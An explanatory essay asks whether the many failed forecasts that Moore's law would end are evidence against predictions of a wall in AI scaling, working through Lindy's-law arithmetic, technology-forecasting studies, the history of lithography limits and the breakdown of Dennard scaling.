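# Failed predictions of the end of Moore's law as evidence about AI scaling

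## Moore's law, AI scaling laws and the argument from failed predictions

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady pace. For decades engineers and journalists have forecast that it would soon end, but chips kept gaining components past most of the dates they named. Artificial intelligence (AI) models have improved as developers trained them with more data and computing power, and critics have forecast several times that the improvement would run into a "wall". Some writers on AI now argue that if forecasts of the end of Moore's law were mostly wrong, forecasts of a wall in AI deserve similar doubt.

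One difficulty comes up at once. People use the name "Moore's law" for several trends, and some of those have already ended.

### What Moore's law is, and what could end

Gordon Moore was director of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), which made an economic argument. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads its cost over more of them. But larger circuits are more likely to have defects, so fewer of them work, and past some point the cost per component rises. Each generation of manufacturing therefore has a number of components per chip at which each component costs least. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965, noted that it had roughly doubled each year, and expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 in 1975.

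Moore's forecast came close. By 1975 Intel, which he had since co-founded, was preparing memory chips with some 32,000 components. That year, his *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) broke down the growth since 1959 by source. The largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines had raised density about 32-fold, for a combined factor of 640. Total growth was about 65,000-fold, so a further factor of about 100 had come from what Moore called cleverness, meaning layouts that wasted less space. Because little wasted space remained, Moore allowed for only one more factor of four from cleverness and forecast that doubling would slow to once every two years by the end of the decade.

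This was a correct forecast that an exponential trend would slow down. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) adds that Moore was partly lucky. He had based his timing on a memory design that failed, and the slowdown came almost immediately. Still, anyone who counts the failed forecasts about Moore's law should also count this successful one.

Mollick argues more broadly that Moore's law looks accurate because people kept changing it. The doubling period went from one year to two, the chips used as data points changed from one period to the next, and the press turned a statement about components into one about performance, which supposedly doubled every eighteen months. Intel's *Press Kit* now defines the law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost", which restores the cost condition from the 1965 version.

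A forecast about Moore's law can refer to at least four quantities, which don't always improve together. These are transistor density (the number of transistors per square millimetre), cost per transistor, speed, and energy efficiency. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015), Chris Mack, a specialist in printing circuit patterns on silicon, described how shrinking transistors once automatically made them faster and more efficient. Those automatic gains stopped in the early 2000s, though transistors kept shrinking. Over the decade before 2015, the cost of a given area of finished silicon rose about 10% a year while the area of a transistor fell about 25% a year, so a transistor became roughly 17% cheaper each year (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825). Mack thought that the rise in cost might soon outweigh the shrinkage. Someone who forecast in 2000 that Moore's law would end within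 ten years was therefore right if they meant speed but wrong if they meant density.

### AI scaling laws

An AI scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), its training data and its compute grow. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. The best-known scaling laws come from a 2020 OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, quotes its central finding: power laws in all three quantities, some of them spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. In the simplest form,

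L = a × C^(−b)

where L is the error in predicting the next piece of text, C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the error by about 11%, and another tenfold would cut what was left by 11% again.

Unlike Moore's law, this formula does not include time. It is closer to Wright's law, proposed in 1936, under which the cost of a product falls as a power of the total quantity produced so far. As Nagy, Farmer and colleagues explain in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), if production grows exponentially, a power law in production becomes an exponential in time, so Wright's law and Moore's law give the same curve. Likewise, if AI compute grows as e^(gt), error falls as e^(−bgt), so the pace of improvement depends on both b and g. A "wall" could therefore mean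 either that the fitted relation stops holding or that it still holds but nobody will pay for the next tenfold increase in compute.

Capability also may not grow as error falls. Marcus has objected since 2022 that predicting words in a sentence is not the deep comprehension that true AI would need, so steady improvement in prediction doesn't guarantee progress toward comprehension. He is right about this, but capability can also grow in ways that the formula leaves out, such as giving a finished model more time to reason before it answers, which Marcus himself described in early 2025 as the next thing to scale.

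### The argument and its arithmetic

In its cautious form, the argument from failed predictions is that people should expect a long, steady trend to continue by default. After many false predictions that it would end, they should want better reasons for the next such prediction than they got for the earlier ones. This is compatible with the trend ending, even soon.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander responds to the remark that every exponential eventually flattens into an S-shaped curve. He agrees, but argues that forecasters keep placing the bend at the time they are writing. United Nations projections repeatedly had falling birth rates level off, while the rates kept falling. Energy forecasters made the same mistake about the growth of solar power. Alexander also cites a trend that did flatten, the airspeed record, which has stood at about 3,500 km/h since the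 last generation of engines reached its limit and nobody had the will to develop a better one. He writes that it is best to understand the process behind a trend. Where people do not understand it, he falls back on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend about which nothing else is known will last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, AI scaling has lasted seven years, so by this rule it would last about seven more, with a 22% chance of ending within two.

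The mathematician's version of the rule is in Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*. Suppose that a thing has the same chance k of ending in each short stretch of time, and that nobody knows k, which might lie anywhere between zero and some maximum K. For a given k, the chance of surviving to age t is e^(−kt). Averaging over all the possible values of k gives (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt), which is very nearly 1/(Kt) once t is large. The chance that something of age t survives a further x years is the ratio of two such terms, t/(t + x). It therefore ends within x years with probability

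x/(t + x).

For AI scaling that is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. The observer has learned that k is probably small, but the derivation does not assume that the trend becomes more durable as it ages.

Ord points out that Lindy's law has two incompatible readings, and the 22% depends on which one is used. The formula above assumes that the *median* remaining life equals the present age, which makes the mean remaining life infinite. If the *mean* remaining life equals the present age instead, the chance of ending within x years is 1 − (t/(t + x))², which is 40% for the same figures. Alexander states the rule both ways and calculates with the median. The choice of starting date affects the result at least as much, as the following cases show.

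| Trend, and year of the estimate | Age (years) | Window (years) | Chance of ending, median reading | Chance of ending, mean reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scaling since 2019, in 2026 | 7 | 2 | 22% | 40% |
| Moore's law since 1965, in 2000 | 35 | 10 | 22% | 40% |
| Moore's law since its 1975 change of pace, in 2000 | 25 | 10 | 29% | 49% |
| Scaling of reasoning time since 2024, in 2026 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 75% |

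Alexander counts a trend's age from the last time the trend changed shape, which favours the 1975 start for Moore's law. The starting date this implies for AI is less clear, because developers have changed what they scale.

The physicist Carlton Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, criticized an equivalent formula that the astrophysicist Richard Gott had proposed for predicting the duration of almost anything. Caves applied it to a woman on her fiftieth birthday, and it gave her an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. These predictions are absurd because they ignore what we already know about human lifespans, and probability theory requires the calculation to start from that knowledge. Alexander's rule is less vulnerable to this objection because he restricts it to cases of real ignorance. It is an open question whether AI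 scaling is such a case.

The Lindy effect may not apply to AI scaling. Ord shows that the effect survives if the risk of ending grows as a power of time, but disappears if the risk grows exponentially, as it does for people in old age. The risk may well grow exponentially for a trend that consumes exponentially more of something finite. Suppose that spending on the largest training runs triples every year and that no company could ever afford more than a hundred times the present amount. The trend then has a little over four years left (ln 100/ln 3 = 4.2), whether it began seven years ago or seventy. A defender of Lindy's law can fairly answer that such ceilings move because people find cheaper ways to do the same thing, and that nobody knows how long they will keep finding them. But that argument depends on engineering and money, not on the age of the trend.

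### The same history, turned around

Marcus draws the opposite lesson from chips. He wrote in 2022 that scaling laws are not universal laws like gravity but "mere observations that might not hold forever", like Moore's law, which he said had arguably begun to slow a decade earlier. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, made the same comparison in late 2024 and thought some scepticism was healthy. The logic is hard to dispute, because a regularity without a known cause can lapse without warning. But the comparison doesn't show when scaling will stop, and the regularity might last another thirty years. Marcus needs his separate arguments about comprehension and reliability to show that scaling is already stopping.

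The end of rising serial speed is more awkward for anyone who trusts the trend. Serial speed is the rate at which a processor carries out instructions one after another, and many people meant this by Moore's law. It improved for decades until the trend broke in the mid-2000s, for physical reasons that engineers had known about well in advance. Someone who studied voltages and leakage might have predicted the break, which reasoning only from the long run of success would have missed. The chip record therefore includes at least one case in which studying the physics worked better than extrapolating, and a tally that covers only transistor density omits it.

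### What a run of failed forecasts can show

A trend ends only once, so the number of false alarms is a poor guide to whether it will end. Suppose a trend lasts 50 years and every year somebody forecasts that it will end within ten years. The forecasts from the first 40 years are wrong and those from the last ten are right, so 80% fail, even though the trend was certain to end. If the trend lasts 100 years, 90% fail. The record looks even worse while the trend continues, because every forecast whose deadline has passed has been wrong.

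Part of the argument still holds, because a long record of indiscriminate warnings is a good reason to ignore the next one. A warning is evidence of an approaching end only if warnings are more common when the end is near. Suppose the starting estimate is the 22% from Lindy's law, and prominent warnings appear in 90% of the years shortly before an end and in 60% of other years. A warning then raises the estimate to 30%. If warnings appear every year regardless, a new one leaves the estimate at 22%. The failed forecasts are not a reason to go below 22%, because that figure already accounts for the trend's survival and counting them again would use the same evidence twice.

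The forecasts are also correlated, because engineers read the same industry roadmaps and worry about the same obstacle at the same time, and journalists quote the engineers. If twenty forecasts have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the usual statistical correction, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), makes them worth about two independent ones. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, list common information, herding and vested interest among the sources of bias in expert opinion. In their example the forecasts were too optimistic, underestimating the cost of nuclear power in the United States by a factor of about three for several decades.

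One objection is that chipmakers got past several different obstacles by different means, and that these successes are closer to independent of one another than the forecasts were. That seems right, but it makes the engineers' achievements the evidence, rather than the forecasters' failures. Mack and Mollick both describe Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies took it as a production target and spent what was needed to meet it. Under such conditions, companies can use a warning to decide where to spend, and the prediction may fail because they acted on it. Whether the same happens in AI depends on how much money and talent its developers can still add, and on whether these can overcome the obstacle.

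### A wider reference class

Moore's law is famous because it lasted. If component counts had levelled off in 1972, few people would now cite Moore's paper as a lesson about forecasting. A fairer estimate of how often such trends continue (the base rate) needs a set of past cases (the reference class) that weren't chosen because they succeeded.

Nagy and colleagues assembled cost and production records for 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, hardware and energy, each covering between 10 and 39 years. They measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of the product. For each past date, they fitted several formulas to the earlier data and compared the forecasts with what followed. Wright's law did best, closely followed by a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Forecasts gradually worsened at longer horizons, with the square root of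 the logarithmic error growing by about 2.5% per year of horizon. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms that Wright's law has only a slight edge and that the two laws mostly err in the same direction.

Farmer and Lafond treated cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. Their forecast projects the average change over the last m years forward. In the basic model, the variance of the forecast error grows with τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years ahead. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in estimating the trend. With m = 5, as in most of their tests, the sum is 10 at five years and 100 at twenty, so the typical error roughly triples between those horizons. Over some 6,000 such forecasts, the observed errors grew with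 the horizon much as the model predicts, once Farmer and Lafond allowed for some carry-over of shocks from one year to the next. Trends did sometimes break, but not by enough or often enough to make forecasting useless.

They found some evidence that progress was a little slower than the extrapolation at horizons beyond about eleven years. By contrast, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a 2021 comparison in which the costs of six energy technologies fell faster than both expert judgement and fitted trends had predicted.

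This is decent support for extrapolating by default, with two reservations. First, some survivorship bias remains. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because they showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data, which excluded short-lived trends. Second, AI is improving fast, and Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were also less predictable. Rates of improvement in the data varied widely, with transistor prices falling by about 39% a year, compared with 10% or less for most of the chemicals.

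Both databases record costs but don't record who warned that a trend was about to end, or why. They can therefore show how well extrapolation does on average, but not how often warnings based on a specific physical reason turned out to be right.

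## Forecasts that chips would stop shrinking, and how lithography passed them

For chips, the missing information exists: who warned of an end, and for what reason. The warnings began before Moore's first paper. Khan (2017), in *Scaling Moore's Wall*, lists several forecasts from 1959 to 1965 that transistors were nearing their limits. All of them assumed that nobody could make a feature smaller than one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre, or 1,000 nanometres), and chipmakers passed that size in the 1980s. The best-known later forecasts are these:

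- From 1977, specialists in chipmaking equipment forecast the end of optical lithography, which prints circuit patterns on silicon by projecting visible or ultraviolet light through a mask. They expected X-rays or electron beams, with their much shorter wavelengths, to replace it. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, found optical machines still dominating production after more than fifteen years of such forecasts.
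- Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, could see no way for conventional optics to print lines finer than 0.18 micron, because almost every material absorbs the light this would take. He admitted that "some of us" had said the same about one micron. By 2010, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026), ultraviolet lasers could print features of 0.022 micron.
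- In the mid-1990s commentators took the price of new factories, which had passed a billion dollars, as a sign that technical barriers were close. Jerry and Dan Hutcheson (1996), in *Technology and Economics in the Semiconductor Industry*, replied that engineers would get around the physical problems, but at a rising price. Factories now cost at least ten times as much, and chips are still shrinking.
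- In September 2007 Moore expected chipmakers to hit a fundamental limit within ten to fifteen years, according to TechCentral.ie's *Moore gives his law 10-15 years* (2007). He added that such limits had always seemed two or three generations away. The fifteen years ran out in 2022 with density still rising, though more slowly.
- Interviewed by Courtland (2015), in *The Law That's Not a Law*, Moore saw his law dying "in the next decade or so", because transistors were getting close to the size of atoms. Ten years later transistor counts were still growing, but they had fallen behind a two-year doubling.
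- In January 2019 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the processor company Nvidia, said that Moore's law "isn't possible anymore", according to PhoneArena's *NVIDIA executive says rule of thumb related to chip performance is dead*. His reason was that gains had slowed from tenfold every five years to perhaps twofold every ten. He still held that the law had ended in January 2026, when Club386's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told me how AI will dominate PC gaming* (2026) quoted him. Density has risen since 2019, by much less than the law requires.

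Some of these forecasts are hard to score. The 1996 article, for example, can be counted either as a failed forecast or as a successful reply to one. Dan Hutcheson now describes it as an argument that Moore's law would continue, and in Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated* he puts his own record on the subject at 38 to 0. Readers at the time took the article differently. The columnist Dick Pountain (1996), in *Idealog 18*, understood it to mean that chips might follow aviation, where planes stopped getting faster after Concorde and fares stopped falling exponentially, but people kept flying. Roy Brander, citing the article in *The End of Moore's Law*, wrote that by the early 2000s all the large chipmakers might have to work together to build a single factory. The magazine's own summary said that the days of runaway growth "may be numbered".

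Moore's record is just as unclear. In STVP's *Betting on the Future of Moore's Law* (2024), a former Intel colleague recalls asking Moore about the law every year and being told each time that it would die soon. But Moore told Courtland that he had never quite predicted the end, and had only said that he could not see past the next couple of generations. He could have said that in any year, so it is weak evidence about when the law would end.

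### The limit calculated in 1977

The forecasts about lithography are more instructive, because they came with a calculation. Rebecca Henderson, an economist at MIT, interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry in 1987 and 1988 and reconstructed it. It starts from the Rayleigh criterion:

resolution = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

Resolution here is the size of the smallest feature that the machine can focus on the silicon wafer, so a lower figure is better. Numerical aperture measures the width of the cone of light that the lens can focus. The constant k₁ covers everything else, including the chemistry of the wafer's light-sensitive coating, called the resist.

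In 1977 experts put k₁ at about 1.0 and the largest practical aperture at 0.167. The machines of the time used 436 nm light, which gives a minimum feature size of 436/0.167 nm, or about 2.6 microns. The shortest wavelength that seemed practical was 240 nm. (Henderson calls this the "i-line", but the i-line is 365 nm.) Optical lithography therefore appeared unable to print features smaller than 240/0.167 nm, or about 1.4 microns.

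A larger lens would have lowered the floor, but the experts had a reason for ruling it out. A wafer is never perfectly flat, so the image has to stay sharp for some distance above and below the surface. This distance is the depth of focus:

depth of focus = k₂ × wavelength / (numerical aperture)²

with k₂ at about 0.5. Doubling the aperture halves the smallest printable feature but cuts the depth of focus to a quarter. In the early 1980s chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution. If k₂λ/NA² has to equal 3k₁λ/NA, the wavelength λ cancels, and the largest usable aperture is k₂/(3k₁) = 0.5/3 = 0.167. A different light source would not have changed that.

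### The assumptions that failed

The Rayleigh criterion was right, and engineers still use it. The experts were wrong about the numbers they put into it.

The limit on lens size came partly from the machines then in use, which scanned the image across the wafer with mirrors. Such mirrors are very hard to build with an aperture above 0.167. Machines with glass lenses went on sale in 1978, and Nikon and Canon, two Japanese companies with long experience in optics, then built much larger lenses than anyone had thought possible. Chipmakers meanwhile learned to work with a depth of focus about equal to the resolution, which allowed apertures of up to 0.5. With 240 nm light, that gives a resolution limit of 480 nm. Better resists and tighter process control also brought k₁ down to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. With k₁ at 0.5 the limit is 240 nm, a sixth of the figure calculated in 1977.

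Henderson thinks the experts made this mistake because they knew their machines so well. After years of small improvements to one design, they no longer noticed that they were making assumptions about the lenses, the resists and the customers' requirements. The worst example was k₁, a single number that summarized a great deal of poorly understood information about a factory. They came to mistake the limits of current machines for the limits of physics. She adds that if X-ray machines had taken over on schedule, historians would have said that the Rayleigh criterion made the change inevitable, and the error could easily have gone unnoticed.

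She concludes that any forecast of a technology's limits from its internal logic is likely to mislead. That is too broad a lesson to draw from one technology, especially one she studied because it had lasted unexpectedly long. But her work does suggest asking how many of the numbers behind any supposed limit come from nature and how many from current practice. By 1994 the experts had moved the floor to about 0.2 micron, which at the industry's pace implied that optical lithography had three or four years left, but that forecast was also wrong.

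### X-rays and electron beams

The rivals failed because they were too slow, not because they lacked resolution. Pease (2005) points out in *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it* that electron beams had drawn lines less than 100 nm wide by 1960 and a 10 nm feature three years later. But an electron beam writes a pattern point by point, so a chip with twice as many transistors takes more writing, and each new generation of chips used up the gains in speed.

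Chip History's *Lithography tool and competitive transition history* gives figures from around 1980. An electron-beam machine cost $2.3 million and exposed at most about three wafers an hour, while the older optical machines cost about $240,000 and exposed 40. The stepper, an optical machine that exposes a wafer one small area at a time, beat both, although it cost $600,000 and exposed only 11 wafers an hour. It left about one defect per square inch, compared with four for the older optical machines, so a working memory chip cost about a fifth as much to make.

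Masks were a problem for X-ray printing because they had to be the same size as the finished pattern and were more fragile than optical masks. An optical machine shrinks the image, so its mask can be five times the size of the pattern. Powerful X-ray sources were also extremely expensive, and IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on the technology. The first X-ray machines aimed at features of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 they needed to reach about 0.1 micron to compete.

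The people who had warned of a barrier near one micron were partly right. Chipmakers introduced a new generation of memory chips in 1978 but could not produce it properly because the lithography was not ready. According to Chip History, Moore's law stalled until 1982.

### Water, repeated exposures and extreme ultraviolet light

By the early 2000s the leading machines used lasers with a wavelength of 193 nm, and chipmakers again needed finer lines. Nikon tried a shorter wavelength, 157 nm. Ordinary lens glass absorbs and distorts that light, so Nikon had to make lenses from calcium fluoride, a brittle crystal that tends to crack when it heats up. Nikon gave up on 157 nm in 2005, after the industry had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

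The Dutch company ASML kept the 193 nm laser and put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, on the advice of Burn Lin, a researcher at the chipmaker TSMC. A lens in air cannot have a numerical aperture above 1. Water raises this limit to about 1.44, and in practice the lenses reached 1.35. The water in effect shortened the wavelength to 134 nm (193/1.44), below the 157 nm that Nikon had been struggling to use.

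The table applies the Rayleigh criterion to each step. From the 193 nm laser onwards, k₁ is set to 0.3 because it cannot go below 0.25 for dense lines printed in one exposure.

| Step | Wavelength (nm) | Numerical aperture | k₁ | Resolution (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines of 1977 | 436 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2,610 |
| Floor expected in 1977 | 240 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1,440 |
| Larger lens | 240 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 480 |
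| Better resists and process control | 240 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 240 |
| 193 nm laser in air | 193 | 0.93 | 0.3 | 62 |
| 157 nm laser in air (abandoned) | 157 | 0.93 | 0.3 | 51 |
| 193 nm laser through water | 193 | 1.35 | 0.3 | 43 |
| Extreme ultraviolet | 13.5 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 12 |
| Extreme ultraviolet, high aperture | 13.5 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 7 |

Resolution improved about 61-fold between the lithography machines of 1977 and those that used a 193 nm laser with water. Larger apertures contributed a factor of 8.1 and lower k₁ a factor of 3.3. Shorter wavelengths contributed a factor of only 2.3, although the experts of 1977 had expected nearly all further progress to come from them.

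To go below about 40 nm, chipmakers exposed the same layer several times and printed part of the pattern each time. Every extra exposure adds steps, cost and chances of misalignment. The alternative was extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The machine hits a falling droplet of molten tin with one laser pulse to flatten it and a second to vaporize it into a hot plasma that gives off the light. Because almost all solid materials absorb this light, the machine has to steer it with extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses.

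Some forecasts about EUV were too optimistic and others too pessimistic. A speaker quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) remembered EUV being presented in 2002 as the next big thing. In 2005, Pease thought it was irrational to keep working on EUV because it performed worse than the technology it was meant to replace, and he didn't expect anything to replace optical lithography within ten years. His ten-year forecast was correct, but continuing the work proved worthwhile. An American research consortium had started on EUV in 1997, and ASML shipped prototypes from 2006, but they were too slow and unreliable to be useful. By 2014 the industry had spent over $20 billion on EUV, by some estimates. It became a commercial success only in 2018, and TSMC was using it in mass production the following year.

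Whether optical lithography has ended depends partly on what counts as optical. Pease classed EUV as a form of X-ray lithography. Under that classification, the forecasters of 1977 were right that X-ray lithography would take over the finest patterns, but they were about thirty years early.

In 2026 the most advanced chips in production are TSMC's "2 nm" and Intel's "18A". These names label a process node, or generation of manufacturing, and the finest printed lines are several times wider than 2 nm. Both companies make the chips on EUV machines with an aperture of 0.33, and print the coarser layers with 193 nm light. ASML also sells a machine with an aperture of 0.55. Intel installed the first one in 2024 and has planned to use this type of machine for its next node. The larger aperture has the same drawback as in 1977, a shallower depth of focus, which by the formula above drops from about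 62 nm to 22 nm.

### What it cost to continue

Moore's main worry in 1995 was money, which he thought would increasingly set the pace of progress. A typical piece of equipment cost about $12,000 in 1968, Intel's first year, and he expected a production tool to cost $12 million within a couple of years.

Factory costs did keep rising. According to a history reposted on SemiWiki, a chip factory cost about $4 million around 1970 and costs $10 billion to $20 billion or more today. If we take $15 billion for 2024, the price has doubled about every four and a half years, a little slower than the four years given by Rock's law, a companion to Moore's law. After inflation, it has doubled about every six years. Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025) reports that TSMC typically spends 30–50% of its revenue on buildings and equipment.

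Few companies can afford this. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still make the most advanced processors, and all three depend on ASML, the sole maker of EUV machines. In 2012, when ASML was struggling to pay for EUV, the three together bought 23% of the company. So the consortium that Brander read about in 1996 did appear in a way, though it funded a machine rather than a factory.

Research effort grew too. The economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which means research effort doubled about every ten years. Someone looking only at the straight line on Moore's graph would not see this growth and might think the trend continued by itself.

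### Moore's law in 2026

In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) compared the number of transistors on processors from 1975 to 2025 with a doubling every two years and concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". Transistor counts also depend on chip area, so they don't measure density alone.

Growth in transistor density has slowed sharply. At the end of 2025, the densest chips on sale had about 35% more transistors per square millimetre than Apple's M1 from 2020. Doubling every two years would have multiplied density by 5.7 over those five years. The comparison slightly overstates the slowdown, because the M1 was ahead of the trend and the first 2 nm chips had not yet reached customers, but those chips won't close the gap. For on-chip memory, which takes up much of a processor's area, TSMC and Intel claim a density improvement of just under 20% at their newest nodes. The industry's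 roadmap has also moved 8 nm lines from 2028 to 2033. It explains the delay partly by saying that better chip design and packaging have made finer lines less urgent. That may be true, but an industry struggling to print finer lines could be expected to give the same explanation.

Manufacturers are working on several improvements. In gate-all-around transistors, the gate, which switches the current, surrounds the channel on every side. TSMC claims about 15% more density for its first node of this kind. Intel has moved the power wiring to the back of the chip, which it says saves 5–10% of the area. Manufacturers also plan to build one transistor on top of another. SemiAnalysis estimates that this would increase density by about 50%, but engineers must first learn to make the upper transistor without ruining the lower one. At the old pace of doubling every two years, a 15% gain took about five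 months and a 50% gain about fourteen.

The cost of making a transistor may already have started to rise. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make at TSMC's 5 nm node and more at newer nodes. The estimate comes from a consultancy's model, not TSMC's accounts. If it is right, Moore's law has ended in its original, economic form, although transistor density is still rising slowly.

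The late forecasts therefore look better than the early ones. Moore's 2015 forecast of a slowdown has held up well. Huang was right about the pace, though he has an interest in saying so, because Nvidia sells improvements that come from design as well as from smaller transistors. Khan compared the industry's experts to Chicken Little, who raises false alarms until the danger is real, and argued in 2017 that the danger had become real. He was right that progress would falter, but he also thought that keeping up the old pace would require a replacement for the silicon transistor, and so far the industry has accepted a slower pace and kept silicon. More specific warnings still failed. Rob Aitken reported in *Moore's Law Ending?* in 2019 that many people doubted whether the transistor design of the time could get below 5 nm without a major rethink, but TSMC went on to use it at 3 nm. The closest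 description of what has happened may be one that Pountain took from the Hutchesons in 1996, about twenty years too early, of an industry that keeps improving its products but no longer gets exponential gains at falling cost.

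## Dennard scaling, the limit that held

Serial speed stopped climbing in the mid-2000s mainly because clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, nearly stopped growing. Clock speed stalled because chips had become too hot. The explanation starts with a rule that Robert Dennard of IBM and five colleagues published in 1974, and an exception they noted in the same paper.

### How smaller transistors ran faster on the same power

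A circuit uses power mainly when it switches. Each time, it charges or discharges a capacitance C (the amount of charge it holds per volt) at the supply voltage V. If the clock ticks f times a second then, leaving out a constant factor,

power = C × V² × f

Dennard's rule is to divide a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same number. Take 1.4, roughly one generation of manufacturing. Capacitance grows with area and falls with the thickness of the insulating layer, so it changes by (1/1.4²)/(1/1.4), or 1/1.4. The current falls by 1.4 as well. Charging the circuit takes a time proportional to C × V/current, which also falls by 1.4, so the clock can run 1.4 times faster. Each circuit then uses

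(1/1.4) × (1/1.4)² × 1.4 = 1/1.4²

or about half the power. It also takes up half the area, so the power per square millimetre (the power density) does not change. A chipmaker gets twice as many circuits, each 1.4 times faster, for the same heat. This is Dennard scaling.

If the voltage stays fixed, the calculation becomes (1/1.4) × 1 × 1.4 = 1. Each circuit uses as much power as before in half the space, so power density doubles every generation and rises 32-fold over five. Keeping the clock speed fixed as well slows the rise but doesn't stop it.

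| Change in one generation | Voltage | Clock speed | Power per circuit | Power density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennard's rule | ÷ 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Voltage falls, clock doubles | ÷ 1.4 | × 2 | × 0.7 | × 1.4 |
| Voltage fixed, clock still rises | × 1 | × 1.4 | × 1 | × 2 |
| Voltage and clock both fixed | × 1 | × 1 | × 0.7 | × 1.4 |

Chipmakers followed the rule only loosely. Shekhar Borkar, a circuit researcher at Intel, found in *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (1999) that the company had kept the voltage constant until transistors reached 0.8 micron and lowered it only after that. Designers were also doubling the clock speed each generation, partly by dividing the work into shorter steps, so power density rose even while the voltage fell. Chips of the 0.6-micron generation already gave off more heat per square centimetre than a kitchen hot plate. According to Rieger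 (2019), in *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography*, power density peaked at about 100 watts per square centimetre in the 65 nm generation, compared with about 70 for the filament of a household light bulb.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor switches on at its threshold voltage. If the supply voltage falls and the threshold doesn't, less voltage is left to drive the current and the transistor slows down, so the two have to fall together. But a transistor below its threshold is not completely off. Some electrons have enough thermal energy to cross anyway, and their number grows exponentially as the threshold falls:

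leakage current ∝ 10^(−threshold voltage/S)

S is the change in voltage that changes the leakage tenfold. For a conventional transistor it cannot be less than (kT/q) × ln 10, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge of an electron. At room temperature this minimum is about 60 millivolts (mV), and real transistors have values between 60 and 100 mV. The minimum doesn't depend on the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't lower it.

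To estimate how quickly leakage would grow, Borkar started from a transistor with a threshold of 450 mV and took S to be 80 mV at 30 °C. Dennard's rule would lower the threshold to about 320 mV in one generation, and leakage would rise 10^(129/80), or about 40-fold. Borkar assumed a smaller cut of 15% per generation and a fivefold rise in leakage. Because each new chip also had about 50% more total transistor width, its leakage current would rise 7.5-fold and, at the lower supply voltage, its leakage power would rise about fivefold. Switching power would stay constant. If leakage power began at 1% of switching power, it would reach 5%, 25% and 125% over the next three generations.

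By the 90 nm generation, chips ran on supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts, and it no longer made sense to lower the voltage further. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) explained in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* that lowering both the supply and threshold voltages again would raise total power for the same performance. Intel's 90 nm Pentium 4, code-named Prescott, lost 35–50% of its power to leakage, according to estimates that the hardware site AnandTech collected in 2005.

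The numbers that failed in the lithography forecasts described the lenses and resists of the time. The 60 mV comes from thermodynamics, and engineers have not found a way to improve it in an ordinary transistor at room temperature. They could cool the chip, since S is proportional to temperature, as Dennard and colleagues discussed, or remove more heat, for example by running liquid through grooves in the back of the chip. Most buyers would not pay for such cooling. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reports that processors' power use had reached a level where further increases were economically questionable. The limit was therefore partly economic, and the economic part also held.

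### The leak that engineers fixed

A second kind of leakage became serious in the same years. An insulating layer separates the gate from the channel that carries the current. Dennard's rule makes this layer thinner each generation, and electrons began to tunnel through it. According to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law*, this leakage becomes significant when the layer is fewer than seven atoms thick.

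This layer must provide enough capacitance for the transistor to work, and capacitance depends on the material as well as the thickness. A material with five times the dielectric constant (written κ or k) gives the same capacitance at five times the thickness, and tunnelling falls exponentially as the layer gets thicker. Engineers had worked on such "high-k" insulators since the mid-1990s without knowing which could be manufactured. In July 2006 Dennard and his colleagues still wrote that thinning the insulator had come to an end "unless a high-κ solution succeeds". In 2007 Intel brought out chips with a hafnium-based insulator, which it had expected to cut gate leakage more than a hundredfold. The limit had been specific to silicon dioxide, the old material, and engineers overcame it much as they had overcome the lithography limits.

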